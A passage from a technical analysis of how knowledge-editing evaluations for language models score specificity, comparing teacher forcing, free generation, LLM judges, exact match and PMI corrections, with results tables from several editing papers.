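| With free generation | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| With a model as judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| With natural stopping | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights alone and store their edits in an added memory.

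The drop from the second row to the third comes from removing teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues attribute it to error propagation, in which a model that writes its own text has to continue from its mistakes. Both rows stop at the length of the reference answer, so by the equivalence proved above, the same answers are completely correct in both, ties aside. The fall from 0.838 to 0.592 for WISE therefore comes entirely from answers that already had at least one wrong token under teacher forcing.

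FT-M's scores fit this reasoning. Without the task instruction, it scored 1.000 under teacher forcing, which means that no token was wrong, so free generation should also give 1.000, and it did. Teacher forcing overstates an editor's accuracy more when more of its answers contain mistakes. In the same comparison, switching to free generation lowered ROME's score only from 0.985 to 0.967, but lowered WISE's from 0.908 to 0.765.

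Free generation still gives some partial credit, because a wrong answer can share words with the right one. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, removes this credit by marking each answer correct or incorrect, and WISE's score drops again, from 0.592 to 0.482. Unlike sample-level accuracy, the judge's score also counts rewordings as correct. If the judge accepted every exact match to the reference, WISE's sample-level accuracy was at most 48%, compared with a token-level accuracy of 84% for the same edits and questions.

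The last row covers text after the end of the reference answer, which the other tests don't check. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", when the reference was "April 1st". Both models got every reference token right, so even sample-level accuracy gives them full marks if it counts only the first n tokens. Some of this drop depends on how strict the judge is, because its instructions list a correct answer repeated several times as an example of an incorrect answer.

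The size of each drop also depends on the order of the changes. Without the task instruction, switching to natural stopping lowers FT-M's score from 1.000 to 0.202, because the instruction helps the model finish its answer.

An experiment by Jeong and colleagues seems to show the same effect of extra text on CounterFact, where partial credit hardly matters because almost all the new answers have one token. After 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3% on the edited facts under teacher forcing. They then let the model write freely on 500 of the cases, cut its text at the first full stop or new line, and required an exact match apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. On this test the model scored 66.6%. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of cases, so the model probably often started with the right token and continued with other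 text.

When edits succeed almost perfectly, partial credit makes little difference. Jeong and colleagues also took only the edits with multi-token answers and compared token-level accuracy with a stricter score that requires every token to rank first under teacher forcing. These figures, for their own editor KLOD, are again about edited facts:

| Model | Dataset | Multi-token answers | Token-level | All tokens right |
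|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | zsRE | 2,313 | 99.85% | 99.61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | zsRE | 2,313 | 99.90% | 99.57% |
| Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CounterFact | 40 | 100% | 100% |

On zsRE, about nine of 2,313 answers failed the strict test for Llama and about ten for Qwen. The strict score also measures how many answers greedy decoding would reproduce up to their length, even though the models generated no text for it. The small gap between the strict and per-token scores does not extend to specificity, because models usually rank far fewer of the answer's tokens first when the question is about an unedited fact.

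### Partial credit without teacher forcing

One way to avoid teacher forcing is to let the model write freely and still count matching tokens. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, use this method for edited facts. The model generates as many tokens as the reference answer has, and the score is the share of positions at which the two texts have the same token:

m = (1/n) Σₜ 1[gₜ = yₜ]

This score depends heavily on alignment. If the model writes "the Illinois Institute of Technology", the extra "the" moves every later token one place to the right, so none of the first four tokens, "the Illinois Institute of", matches the reference at the same position. A wrong answer of the same shape scores much higher, as the following examples show. They again treat each word as one token and assume that "Institute of Technology" ranks first after "Illinois".

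| What the model writes | Teacher forcing | Free generation | All tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Institute of Technology | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| the Illinois Institute of Technology | 75% | 0% | 0 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Northwestern University | 75% | 0% | 0 |

Teacher forcing gives the last three answers the same score because only the first token of each is wrong. Free generation gives them different scores, but it scores the answer naming the wrong institute above the one naming the right institute with an article in front. Sample-level accuracy also marks the answer with the article wrong unless the tester removes such words first.

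For unrelated questions, Fang and colleagues compare the last few tokens of the original model's output with the last few tokens of the edited model's. Because they count from the end, an extra word at the beginning doesn't affect the comparison if both outputs stop in the same way, but an extra word at the end misaligns the tokens.

### The same comparison on unedited facts

Yang and colleagues also tested specificity, but they scored the same edited models under the complete usual test and the complete realistic test instead of changing the modules one at a time. For QAEdit, they took the unrelated questions from zsRE, such as one about when a clock tower in London was built.

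After 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits with WISE, Llama-3-8b scored 0.743 on unrelated questions in the usual test and 0.104 in the realistic one. With FT-M, it scored 0.127 and 0.004. The damage looks far worse in the realistic test, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from teacher forcing and how much from the instruction, the judge or the longer output.

Yang and colleagues also do not say whether they scored against QAEdit's dataset answer for each unrelated question ("1859" for the clock tower) or against the model's answer before the edit. GRACE's results suggest they used the model's earlier answer. GRACE scored 1.000 in both tests, and Llama-3-8b could hardly have answered 1,000 unrelated questions without an error. An editor that left all the model's earlier answers unchanged would get exactly this score if those answers were the reference.

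The realistic test sometimes gives the higher score. After 1,000 CounterFact edits with WISE, the same model scored 0.621 on unedited facts in the usual test and 0.912 in the realistic one. With single WISE edits, the difference was smaller, at 0.847 and 0.931. If the answers to CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are mostly single tokens, like its new answers, the usual test gave little partial credit for the realistic test to remove.

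The task instruction may explain the rise. WISE's router sends each question either to the original weights or to the memory that holds the edits. An instruction in front of the question makes it look less like the prompts used for editing, so more questions may go to the original weights and get their old answers. That would also weaken the edits, and the success rate on edited facts did fall, from 0.158 to 0.027. But the switch to a judge and free generation could have contributed to both changes, and only a test that varied the instruction alone on unedited facts could isolate its effect.

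## How can a model score well without using the question?

A model can rank "Institute of Technology" first after "Massachusetts" without being given a question, because these words often occur together. Liu and colleagues call such tendencies query-independent biases, meaning preferences for certain answers or word sequences that the model has whatever the question is. These biases can raise both token-level and comparison accuracy.

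A model can score well on token-level accuracy without using the question because the tester supplies the earlier answer tokens before the model predicts the next one. Without the question "Where does Mike work?", a model given "Illinois", the first word of a four-word answer, still earns three quarters of the credit if it ranks each of the other three words first.

In comparison accuracy, the choice of answers can let a model score well without using the question. London appears in far more text than Ankara, so it is probably the likelier continuation of most sentences that begin "The company is headquartered in". A model will therefore tend to pass the test if London is the reference answer and Ankara the rival, and to fail it if the roles are reversed.

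Each answer token's probability depends on both the question and the answer tokens before it. To measure how much the question contributes, a tester has to compute the answer's probability without the question.

### Splitting a comparison into two parts

Let d be a neutral prompt, which has the same form as the question q but does not name the subject, such as "It is headquartered in". For a reference answer y and a rival r, the difference in log-probability is

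log P(y | q) − log P(r | q) = B + Q

where

- B = log P(y | d) − log P(r | d)
- Q = [log P(y | q) − log P(y | d)] − [log P(r | q) − log P(r | d)]

B is the reference answer's advantage over the rival when the prompt names no subject, so it does not depend on the question. Q is the part that does, and it is positive if naming the subject helps the reference more than the rival. The equation holds for any neutral prompt, because the terms with d cancel. The reference wins the comparison if B + Q is above zero, so it wins even with a negative Q if B is large enough.

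Suppose a company has its headquarters in London, and an edit changes another London company's headquarters to Ankara. Suppose also that the edit does not affect the neutral prompt. The probabilities below are invented.

| Prompt | London | Ankara | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.9 |
| Names the company, before the edit | 0.40 | 0.0005 | 6.7 |
| Names the company, after the edit | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.3 |

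B is 3.9 both before and after the edit, while Q falls from 2.8 to −1.6. In the edited model, naming the company makes Ankara ten times as probable as in the neutral prompt and London only twice as probable, so the question now favours the wrong city. London is still ten times as probable as Ankara, because it was 50 times as probable in the neutral prompt. The question therefore scores 1 both before and after the edit.

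A bias can also lower the score. In the earlier example about Mike, "Institute" has a probability of 0.60 after "Illinois" but 0.90 after "Massachusetts". The last three words together multiply the reference's probability by 0.56 and the rival's by 0.87, so the reference is more probable overall only if "Illinois" is at least 1.55 times as probable as "Massachusetts". If "Illinois" has a probability of 0.14 and "Massachusetts" 0.10, the model favours the right institute at the only word where the names differ. But the complete names have probabilities of 0.079 and 0.087, so the question scores 0.

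### Scores on questions the model gets wrong

One way to look for these biases is to score a model on facts it does not hold. Liu and colleagues' judge had sorted 2,000 questions per dataset by whether the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the dataset's answer, and they computed the usual scores separately for the two groups.

| Dataset and score | Response agrees with dataset | Response disagrees |
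|---|---|---|
| zsRE, token-level accuracy | 40.6% (33% of questions) | 37.6% (67% of questions) |
| MCF, comparison accuracy | 97.6% (51% of questions) | 81.2% (49% of questions) |

Token-level accuracy differs by only 3.0 points between facts the model holds and facts it doesn't, and part of that gap could be noise. If scores vary from question to question about as much as in the ROME experiments, the 95% margin of error for a difference between groups of this size is about 2.4 points.

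Suppose an edit made the model forget every fact in the first group, and its accuracy on those questions fell to the level of the second group. Token-level accuracy on the whole test set would fall by only about one point, from 38.6% to 37.6%. A tester could easily dismiss this change as noise, and two editors that did very different amounts of damage could get similar specificity scores.

Comparison accuracy does better. The model fails 2.4% of the comparisons in the first group and 18.8% in the second, almost eight times as many. If the model forgot everything in the first group, the overall score would fall by about eight points. The second group still supplies about 40 (0.49 × 81.2) of the roughly 89 points that the unedited model scores on MCF, so almost half the score comes from questions that the model answers wrongly when it writes its own response.

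### Other explanations for the high scores

These tests show that the model can score well without being able to give the right answer. Liu and colleagues take the 37.6% as evidence of query-independent bias, but the model saw the question in every test, so the results don't show that it can score well without using the question.

Chance explains part of the comparison accuracy. A model that chose between the two answers at random would get 50%, which would account for about 25 of the 40 points from the second group and leave about 15 to explain. Chance explains almost none of the token-level score, since a token picked at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 would almost never be right.

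Partial knowledge could explain many of the remaining comparison points. A model asked where the football club Gençlerbirliği has its headquarters might answer "Istanbul" and still find Ankara more probable than Glasgow, because the club's name is Turkish. The answer is wrong, but the preference for Ankara comes from the question. If an edit destroyed that preference, the model would have lost some real knowledge, and comparison accuracy should fall.

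The question can also help the model predict later tokens. One zsRE question is "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", and the reference answer is "Hugo Weaving". Suppose the model names a different actor, and the tester then supplies "Hugo". The model may well rank "Weaving" first, because the question is about a film and Hugo Weaving is a famous actor. Without the question, it might rank "Boss" higher, after the fashion brand. The model can therefore get "Weaving" right by using the question to narrow the answer to an actor, even if it hasn't stored who played the father.

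The token-level gap is also small partly because correct answers receive too little credit. The model scores only 40.6% on questions it answers correctly. Chat models often begin a response with words other than the answer, so they miss the first reference token even when the response goes on to give the correct answer.

The judge may also have put some questions in the wrong group. If the facts the model really doesn't hold score 50% on the comparison, and misplaced ones score 97.6% like the rest of the first group, the judge would have had to misplace about two thirds of the second group to bring its score up to 81.2%. This is very unlikely. The second group's sample-level accuracy of 0.0% also means that the judge did not reject any response that matched the reference exactly, though it could still have made mistakes about rewordings. Random mistakes make the groups more alike, so the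 true gaps are probably somewhat larger than the measured ones.

### Do CounterFact's false answers tilt the test?

CounterFact's false answers are meant to be improbable before editing. If a false answer is improbable whatever the prompt, the original answer has an advantage on every neighbourhood prompt, and the test is easier than it looks.

Whether a model can score well without using the question depends on why the false answer is improbable. Glasgow is an unlikely location for Gazi University because the university's name is Turkish. That reason depends on the subject and applies equally to the Turkish neighbours, so it doesn't unfairly favour the original answer. But a city that rarely appears in any text about headquarters would be less probable than Ankara whatever organisation the prompt named.

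Meng and colleagues drew each false answer by weighted sampling from the objects listed for the same relation in ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts. They do not describe checking each one against a model's probabilities. The false answers are improbable on average but not in every case, since unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 22.2% of the edit prompts.

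If the weights reflect how often each object occurs, the original and false answers come from almost the same distribution. A preference for common answers then hurts about as often as it helps, unless one answer dominates the relation. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from LAMA, a widely used set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, where the answer for musical genre is "jazz" more than 70% of the time.

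Suppose an editing dataset had the same imbalance, with jazz as the original answer in 70% of the records and many rare genres in the rest. Consider a model that always prefers jazz and guesses when jazz isn't an option:

- In 70% of records, jazz is the original answer, so the false answer must be something else. The model passes all of these.
- In about 21% (70% of the remaining 30%), jazz is the false answer. The model fails all of these.
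- In the other 9%, neither answer is jazz. The model passes half of them by luck.

Its comparison accuracy is about 74.5%, although it knows nothing about any subject. The advantage arises because jazz can't be its own rival.

The scores of small models suggest that comparison accuracy requires little detailed knowledge. In the ROME experiments, unedited GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, scored 74.9% on neighbourhood prompts. GPT-J, which is about 17 times larger, scored 83.0%. The difference would probably be bigger if the score mainly reflected how many facts a model holds. However, even a small model may have learned that Turkish names go with Turkish cities, so these figures don't show whether the scores come from bias or partial knowledge.

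A head start also doesn't guarantee a high score after editing. Meng and colleagues trained a version of MEND on CounterFact, and its edits lowered GPT-2 XL's score on neighbourhood prompts to 5.5%, far below chance. This happened because the edits made the new answer more probable for the neighbours too.

### Asking without the subject

Researchers in fact probing, which tests what facts a model holds, have measured this kind of bias directly by removing the subject from the prompt. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT-large, a model that fills in blanks. They replaced the name in sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ..." with a second blank and recorded the model's predicted answers. In more than half of the relations, the predictions with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6.

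They also built a new dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA but in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. The five most common correct answers per relation covered 48% of the questions in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI, but the model's five most common predictions covered 58% in LAMA and still covered 52% in WIKI-UNI. If the model had relied on the subjects, its predictions should have spread out much more on WIKI-UNI. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

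Some prompts raised accuracy on the LAMA dataset for reasons unrelated to their meaning. When a model was tested on where people worked, the prompt "used to work in" gave 11.0% accuracy and "was born in" gave 40.3%. The second prompt is about a different fact, but the cities it leads the model to predict happen to match the dataset's answers better.

Other papers describe the same effect. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) calls it object bias and gives the example of a model that prefers "French" to "English" as the native language of an unnamed person. *UniArk* (2024) splits the probability of a fact into several parts, including the object's probability given only the prompt template.

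Xu and colleagues computed a baseline score from prompts with the subject removed. They took BERT-base's highest-ranked answer to each prompt and used it for every question about that relation. On LAMA, this scored 5.2% with hand-written prompts and 16.5% with OptiPrompt, a method that tunes prompts on a separate set of facts. The OptiPrompt baseline was about a third of what OptiPrompt scored with the subjects included. On WIKI-UNI, both baselines scored below 2%.

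They then tried to remove the bias. A model represents each prompt internally as a vector just before it predicts the answer. They subtracted the vector for the prompt without its subject from the vector for the full prompt. The table gives the accuracy with hand-written prompts.

| Model | Dataset | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | LAMA | 37.1% | 32.4% |
| BERT-base | WIKI-UNI | 20.0% | 24.2% |
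| Llama 2 7B | LAMA | 51.9% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | WIKI-UNI | 27.5% | 31.9% |

The bias raised scores on the unbalanced dataset and lowered them on the balanced one. For example, before the correction, BERT-base completed a sentence about the religion of Albanians with "Christian", a word it gave a probability of about 90% when the sentence named nobody. After the correction, it answered "Muslim", the answer in LAMA. The gains and losses were of similar size in Llama 2, so the problem isn't limited to older models that fill in blanks.

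Multiple-choice tests are closer in form to comparison accuracy, since the answers come with the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes an experiment that gave language models only the answer options. In 11 of 12 cases, they did significantly better than a baseline that always picks the most common answer. The paper recommends reporting the options-only score next to the normal one.

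### Subtracting the question-free probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed a correction for multiple-choice tests. They were concerned about right answers that lose because of unusual wording. For instance, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranks "U.S. of A." below "Canada". Their score, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), divides an answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt:

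PMI(y) = log P(y | q) − log P(y | d)

The difference between two answers' PMI scores equals Q, the part of the comparison that depends on the question. In the London and Ankara example, the edited model makes London 2 times as probable after the question as after the neutral prompt, and Ankara 10 times as probable. Ankara therefore scores higher, and the corrected test detects the change that the ordinary one missed.

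The neutral prompt has to suggest the right kind of answer. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to answers without any context "vary wildly", so they usually used the end of the original prompt as the neutral prompt. For questions about causes, this was the word "because".

They also scored the answers using only the neutral prompt, to check whether the model used the question at all. The table shows some of their results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters. COPA has two options per question and the others have four, so random guessing would get 50% on COPA and 25% on the others.

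| Dataset | Neutral prompt only | Ordinary probability | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 56.0% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy | 36.2% | 73.5% | 63.3% |

On OpenBookQA, the neutral prompt does much worse than random guessing, so the right answers tend to be less probable than the wrong ones without the question. The correction removes this disadvantage and raises accuracy by almost 25 points. On ARC Easy and HellaSwag, the right answers tend to be more probable without the question, and accuracy falls when the correction removes that advantage. Holtzman and colleagues found that many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, such as a standard explanation of how clouds form.

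PMI was the best method, or tied for best, on 10 of the 16 test sets with this model. Shi, Michael and colleagues (2022), in *kNN-Prompt*, had similarly mixed results when they applied PMI to nine classification tasks with GPT-2 Large. Average accuracy rose from 56.2% to 65.0%, mostly because of large gains on reviews, but accuracy fell slightly on two topic classification tasks.

A lower score after the correction is a drawback in an exam, where the aim is to pick as many right answers as possible, but it matters much less in a specificity test, which is meant to detect changes in how the model uses the question.

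### Could these methods improve specificity tests?

Nobody seems to have used either a subject-free baseline or PMI to measure specificity. The closest experiment in the editing literature is by Meng and colleagues, who wanted to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject in 1,000 factual statements, and the average probability of the correct object fell from about 27% to 8.5%. The correct object therefore kept almost a third of its probability with the subject obscured, although some information about the subject may have survived the noise.

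Editing researchers have instead looked for scores that do not depend on a pair of answers. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduces a score that uses KL divergence to compare the full probability distributions of the pre-edit and post-edit models on neighbourhood prompts. Liu and colleagues also compare the two models directly, at the last token of the question, so that earlier answer tokens cannot help a model predict later ones. Query-independent biases can still affect this method, although they describe it as free of them. If both models tend to begin every response with "The", their most probable next token will be the same even if one of them has lost the fact.

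A subject-free baseline would be easy to add to the existing scores. For token-level accuracy, the tester would delete the question, supply the answer tokens as before, and count how many still rank first. If a model scored 38% with the question and 30% without it, at most a small part of its score could depend on facts it has stored about the subject. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is less suitable here because it would have to re-rank the whole vocabulary, and a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would have a very high PMI even though it was still a very poor answer.

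For comparison accuracy, the tester would need the probabilities of both answers after each template with the subject removed. The wording of this neutral prompt would matter, because "It is headquartered in" could refer to a company or a football club, and "The Turkish club is headquartered in" gives away much of the answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that removing the subject may not be the best way to estimate the bias.

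PMI also has a problem in knowledge editing that it doesn't have in ordinary question answering, because an edit can change the neutral probabilities. For example, an edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow might make Glasgow more probable in every sentence about headquarters.

| Prompt and model | Ankara | Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, pre-edit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neutral, post-edit | 0.01 | 0.10 |
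| Names Gençlerbirliği, post-edit | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The edited model now places the football club in Glasgow, and the ordinary comparison correctly scores it 0. Dividing each answer's probability by its post-edit neutral probability gives Ankara 20 and Glasgow 3, so the model passes. The division has removed the damage as if it were a bias. Dividing by the pre-edit neutral probabilities gives 20 and 30, and the model correctly fails. A specificity test that used PMI would therefore need neutral probabilities from the pre-edit model.

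Another option is to balance the dataset, as Cao and colleagues did with WIKI-UNI. For every record that changes London to Ankara, the dataset could include one that changes Ankara to London. A model that always preferred London would then pass the neighbourhood prompts of one record and fail those of the other, so it would average 50%.

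## Why is the strict score so low, and so rarely reported?

Language models seldom produce the exact reference answers in a specificity test, even before anyone edits them. Liu and colleagues measured the sample-level accuracy of three unedited models:

| Unedited model | MCF | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 10.5% | 0% |

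Any loss has to be measured against these starting scores. If an edited Llama scores 20% on MCF, it fails four questions in five, but the edit lowered its score by only 1.3 points. On zsRE, a score of 0.2% on 2,000 questions is about four correct answers.

### Missing knowledge and different wording

A model can fail the strict test because it doesn't hold the fact or because it states the fact in other words. The experiment in which a judge sorted the unedited Llama's responses makes it possible to separate these causes. Of the responses that agreed with the dataset's answer (33% on zsRE and 51% on MCF), only 0.5% on zsRE and 35.7% on MCF matched the reference string exactly. None of the disagreeing responses did, so

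S = (share of responses that agree) × (share of agreeing responses that match the string)

This gives 0.33 × 0.005, or about 0.2%, on zsRE and 0.51 × 0.357, or about 18%, on MCF. The MCF figure is three points below the 21.3% in the table, probably because the judge evaluated only a sample of the neighbourhood prompts.

Differences in wording lower Llama's zsRE score by a factor of about 200, and missing knowledge lowers it by a factor of about three. If Llama held every fact in zsRE but still matched the reference wording only 0.5% of the time, its score would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. If it held no more facts than it does now but always used the reference wording, its score would be 33%. On MCF, the corresponding factors are 2.8 for wording and 2.0 for missing knowledge.

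Liu and colleagues illustrate the wording problem with "MIT", which the strict test marks wrong if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The test also rejects a full-sentence reply or the right name in lower case. Even a space can matter, because many vocabularies have one token for "Illinois" at the start of a text and another for "Illinois" after a space. A program that compares tokens can therefore reject an answer that looks identical to the reference.

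Scores are much lower on zsRE than on CounterFact partly because the prompts take a different form. A CounterFact prompt is usually an unfinished sentence, such as "Clay Matthews Jr. plays as", and the natural next word is the answer. A zsRE prompt is a question, which a chat model tends to answer with a sentence. GPT-2 XL is not a chat model and also scores 0% on zsRE, but it holds fewer facts and was not trained to follow a question with a bare answer.

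The same model got a much higher strict score in a different test. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* reports that the unedited Llama scored 16.2% on unrelated zsRE questions by exact match and 44.4% when a judge graded the answers. If the judge accepted every exact match, about 36% of the accepted answers matched the reference string exactly, compared with 0.5% in the other experiment. The prompt is the likely reason, because the paper appears to use the task instruction from Yang and colleagues' realistic test, which would encourage short answers. The questions also differed, and the rules for comparing text may have too, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

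Editing can raise the strict score. Liu and colleagues found that 2,000 zsRE edits with MEMIT took Llama from 0.2% to 5.1% on the unrelated questions, and that another editor, AdaEdit, took it to 10.0%, a rise from about four correct answers to about 200. The edits were about other subjects, so they can hardly have taught the model 200 unrelated facts. But every zsRE edit trains the model to follow a question with a short answer and nothing else. If the model starts answering other questions this way, its answers will match the reference string for more of the facts it already held.

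### The floor effect

A score that starts near zero has almost no room to fall. Suppose an edit makes Llama lose all four of its correct zsRE answers and gain none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would be losses one time in 16. A two-sided test, which also counts four gains, doubles that to one in eight. Both probabilities are above the usual threshold of one in 20, so the test couldn't show that the edit did harm even though the model lost every fact it had answered correctly.

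The same model answers about 426 of 2,000 MCF questions correctly before editing. If it lost a tenth of those correct answers and gained none, the change would be far too large to attribute to chance.

The GPT-2 XL results on zsRE show the floor effect. Editing with WISE cut token-level accuracy from 24.9% to 8.2%, but the strict score was 0% both before and after. The nine editors that Liu and colleagues tested on this model had strict scores between 0% and 0.7%, or zero to 14 correct answers. Most of these differences are too small to rank the editors. Two measurements of the unedited Qwen model in the same paper gave 0.0% and 0.4%, a gap as wide as many of those between editors.

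The strict score works better on MCF. Qwen's score started at about 15% and fell to 9.8% after editing with MEMIT and to 6.2% with AlphaEdit, so with AlphaEdit it lost more than half of its exact answers. On Llama, however, most editors left the strict score between 20% and 25%, close to where it began.

Whole-answer scores can also show losses on zsRE when they start well above zero. The table gives results from *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* for unrelated questions. One of the editors, RLEdit, uses a second network to compute the weight changes (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*). UltraEdit is another editor designed for long sequences of edits.

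| Model | Editor | Token-level | Exact match | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 38.2% | 16.2% | 44.4% |
| | AlphaEdit | 33.0% | 12.4% | 42.1% |
| | RLEdit | 49.2% | 14.2% | 41.0% |
| | UltraEdit | 46.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 38.6% | 11.9% | 34.5% |
| | AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 6.6% | 23.8% |
| | RLEdit | 46.1% | 11.5% | 31.4% |
| | UltraEdit | 39.6% | 12.8% | 35.2% |

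With AlphaEdit on Qwen, token-level accuracy rose by five points, while the exact-match score fell by almost half and the judge's score by almost a third. Someone who saw only the token-level scores would conclude that the edits had done no harm. With RLEdit on Llama, token-level accuracy rose by 11 points and the other two scores fell slightly. With about 1,000 questions, those slight falls could be noise.

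The unedited Llama also scores higher with the judge than on token-level accuracy, so partial credit is not always generous.

### What recent papers report

The table shows how practice varies across nine papers, seven of which were discussed earlier. The other two are new here. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether edits survive when other text comes before the prompt. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor for making several kinds of edits one after another, such as edits to facts and to safety-related behaviour.

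| Work | Year | Main subject | Score for unedited facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2025 | editor | teacher forcing, according to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* |
| Park and colleagues | 2025 | test set and editor | search for the answer in generated text |
| Pohl and colleagues | 2025 | evaluation | token by token, and a search for the answer in generated text |
| Yang and colleagues | 2025 | evaluation | token-level accuracy, and a judge |
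| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | evaluation | sample-level, token-level and comparison accuracy, and direct comparisons of the two models |
| *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* | 2026 | evaluation | token-level accuracy, exact match and a judge |
| Fang and colleagues | 2026 | editor | matching tokens in the pre-edit and post-edit outputs |
| Jeong and colleagues | 2026 | editor | token-level, with the pre-edit model's predictions as the reference |
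| Liang and colleagues | 2026 | editor | "Locality", next to a separate "Specificity" column; the definitions are in an appendix |

Of these nine papers, only Liu and colleagues and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* clearly report exact match with the dataset's answer for unedited facts in their main results. Both study evaluation rather than present a new editor. Whole-answer scoring is more common than exact match, because a judge or a text search also marks each answer right or wrong. The nine papers are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of the literature uses each score.

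Column headings are an unreliable guide to what a paper measured. Most papers report edit success, generalization, and either specificity or locality. Liang and colleagues report specificity, generalization and locality, so their "Specificity" column seems to hold edit success. If so, it isn't comparable with the specificity column in other papers.

### Why do most papers leave it out?

Liu and colleagues guess in an appendix that the strict score is rarely used because it is too difficult and every method scores very low. This explanation fits zsRE, where the floor effect makes the score close to useless without a better prompt. It fits MCF much less well, since the strict scores of edited Qwen models range from 6.2% to 14.6%, which is enough to tell some editors apart.

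The evidence for convention is more direct. Fang and colleagues say they chose their scores "following prior work", and Jeong and colleagues say they follow "standard knowledge editing protocols". Liu and colleagues themselves took their datasets and their scores for edit success from the paper that introduced AlphaEdit. Convention also keeps a new editing method's results comparable with older ones. This explains why papers keep the usual score, but not why they don't add the strict one in another column.

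Inherited code is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Several groups draw on EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for knowledge editing. Park and colleagues took their MEMIT settings from it, and Liang and colleagues followed EasyEdit's successor in choosing their datasets. Borrowing settings or datasets doesn't show that anyone copied the scoring code, and Park and colleagues wrote their own, stricter test.

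The evidence for inherited definitions is clearer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* defines specificity with a whole-answer formula like the one in the MEMIT appendix. Its teacher-forced results can't come from that formula. With 1,000 questions, a share of right answers must be a multiple of 0.1%, but the unedited Llama's teacher-forced score is 38.21%. Llama's exact-match and judge scores are all multiples of 0.1%. So more than three years after MEMIT, a paper still printed a whole-answer formula next to token-level numbers.

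Strict scoring may also be rare because it needs short answers. An exact match is informative only if the model can be prompted to give a bare answer, and older models often can't be. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* leaves out GPT-J and similar models because they respond too poorly to such prompts, yet many of the older tables cover these models. Teacher forcing avoids the problem because it works with any model and any prompt.

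Two other explanations for why the strict score is rarely reported are weak. zsRE has no rival answers for its unrelated questions, but the strict score can be computed without them. Computing time is only a small obstacle. In one timing comparison, generating answers for an exact match took 1.82 minutes, about 36 times as long as the 0.05 minutes for teacher forcing.

Convention and comparability are the best-supported reasons, and the very low zsRE scores probably reinforce them. Nobody seems to have asked editing researchers directly.

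### Can whole-answer scoring forgive differences in wording?

A tester can keep the all-or-nothing rule but accept more than one string. Suppose the question is where Ana works and the reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The table compares an exact match with two looser rules.

| Response | Exact match | Contains the reference | Contains the reference or "MIT" |
|---|---|---|---|
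| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | right | right | right |
| Ana works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | wrong | right | right |
| Ana works at MIT. | wrong | wrong | right |
| Ana left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Stanford. | wrong | right | right |
| I'm not permitted to share that. | wrong | wrong | right, if the search ignores capitals |

A careful human would accept the first three responses and reject the last two. None of the three rules does this.

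Park and colleagues use a containment test. They let the model write up to 50 tokens and count an edit as successful only if the text includes the new answer and omits the original one. They don't state their rule for specificity, but the natural counterpart is to check whether responses about other subjects contain the original answer. The unedited Llama scores 48.1% on CounterFact and 30.3% on zsRE.

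These figures are close to the 51% and 33% that Liu and colleagues' judge accepted for the same model, so a simple text search seems to recover most of the answers that an exact match rejects. The two methods could still accept answers to different questions and have similar averages. Containment scores are also high enough before editing to show a large drop afterwards. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, Llama's specificity ranged from 14.7% with the editor EMMET to 47.5% with PMET. On zsRE, it fell from 30.3% to 1.0% with FT-M.

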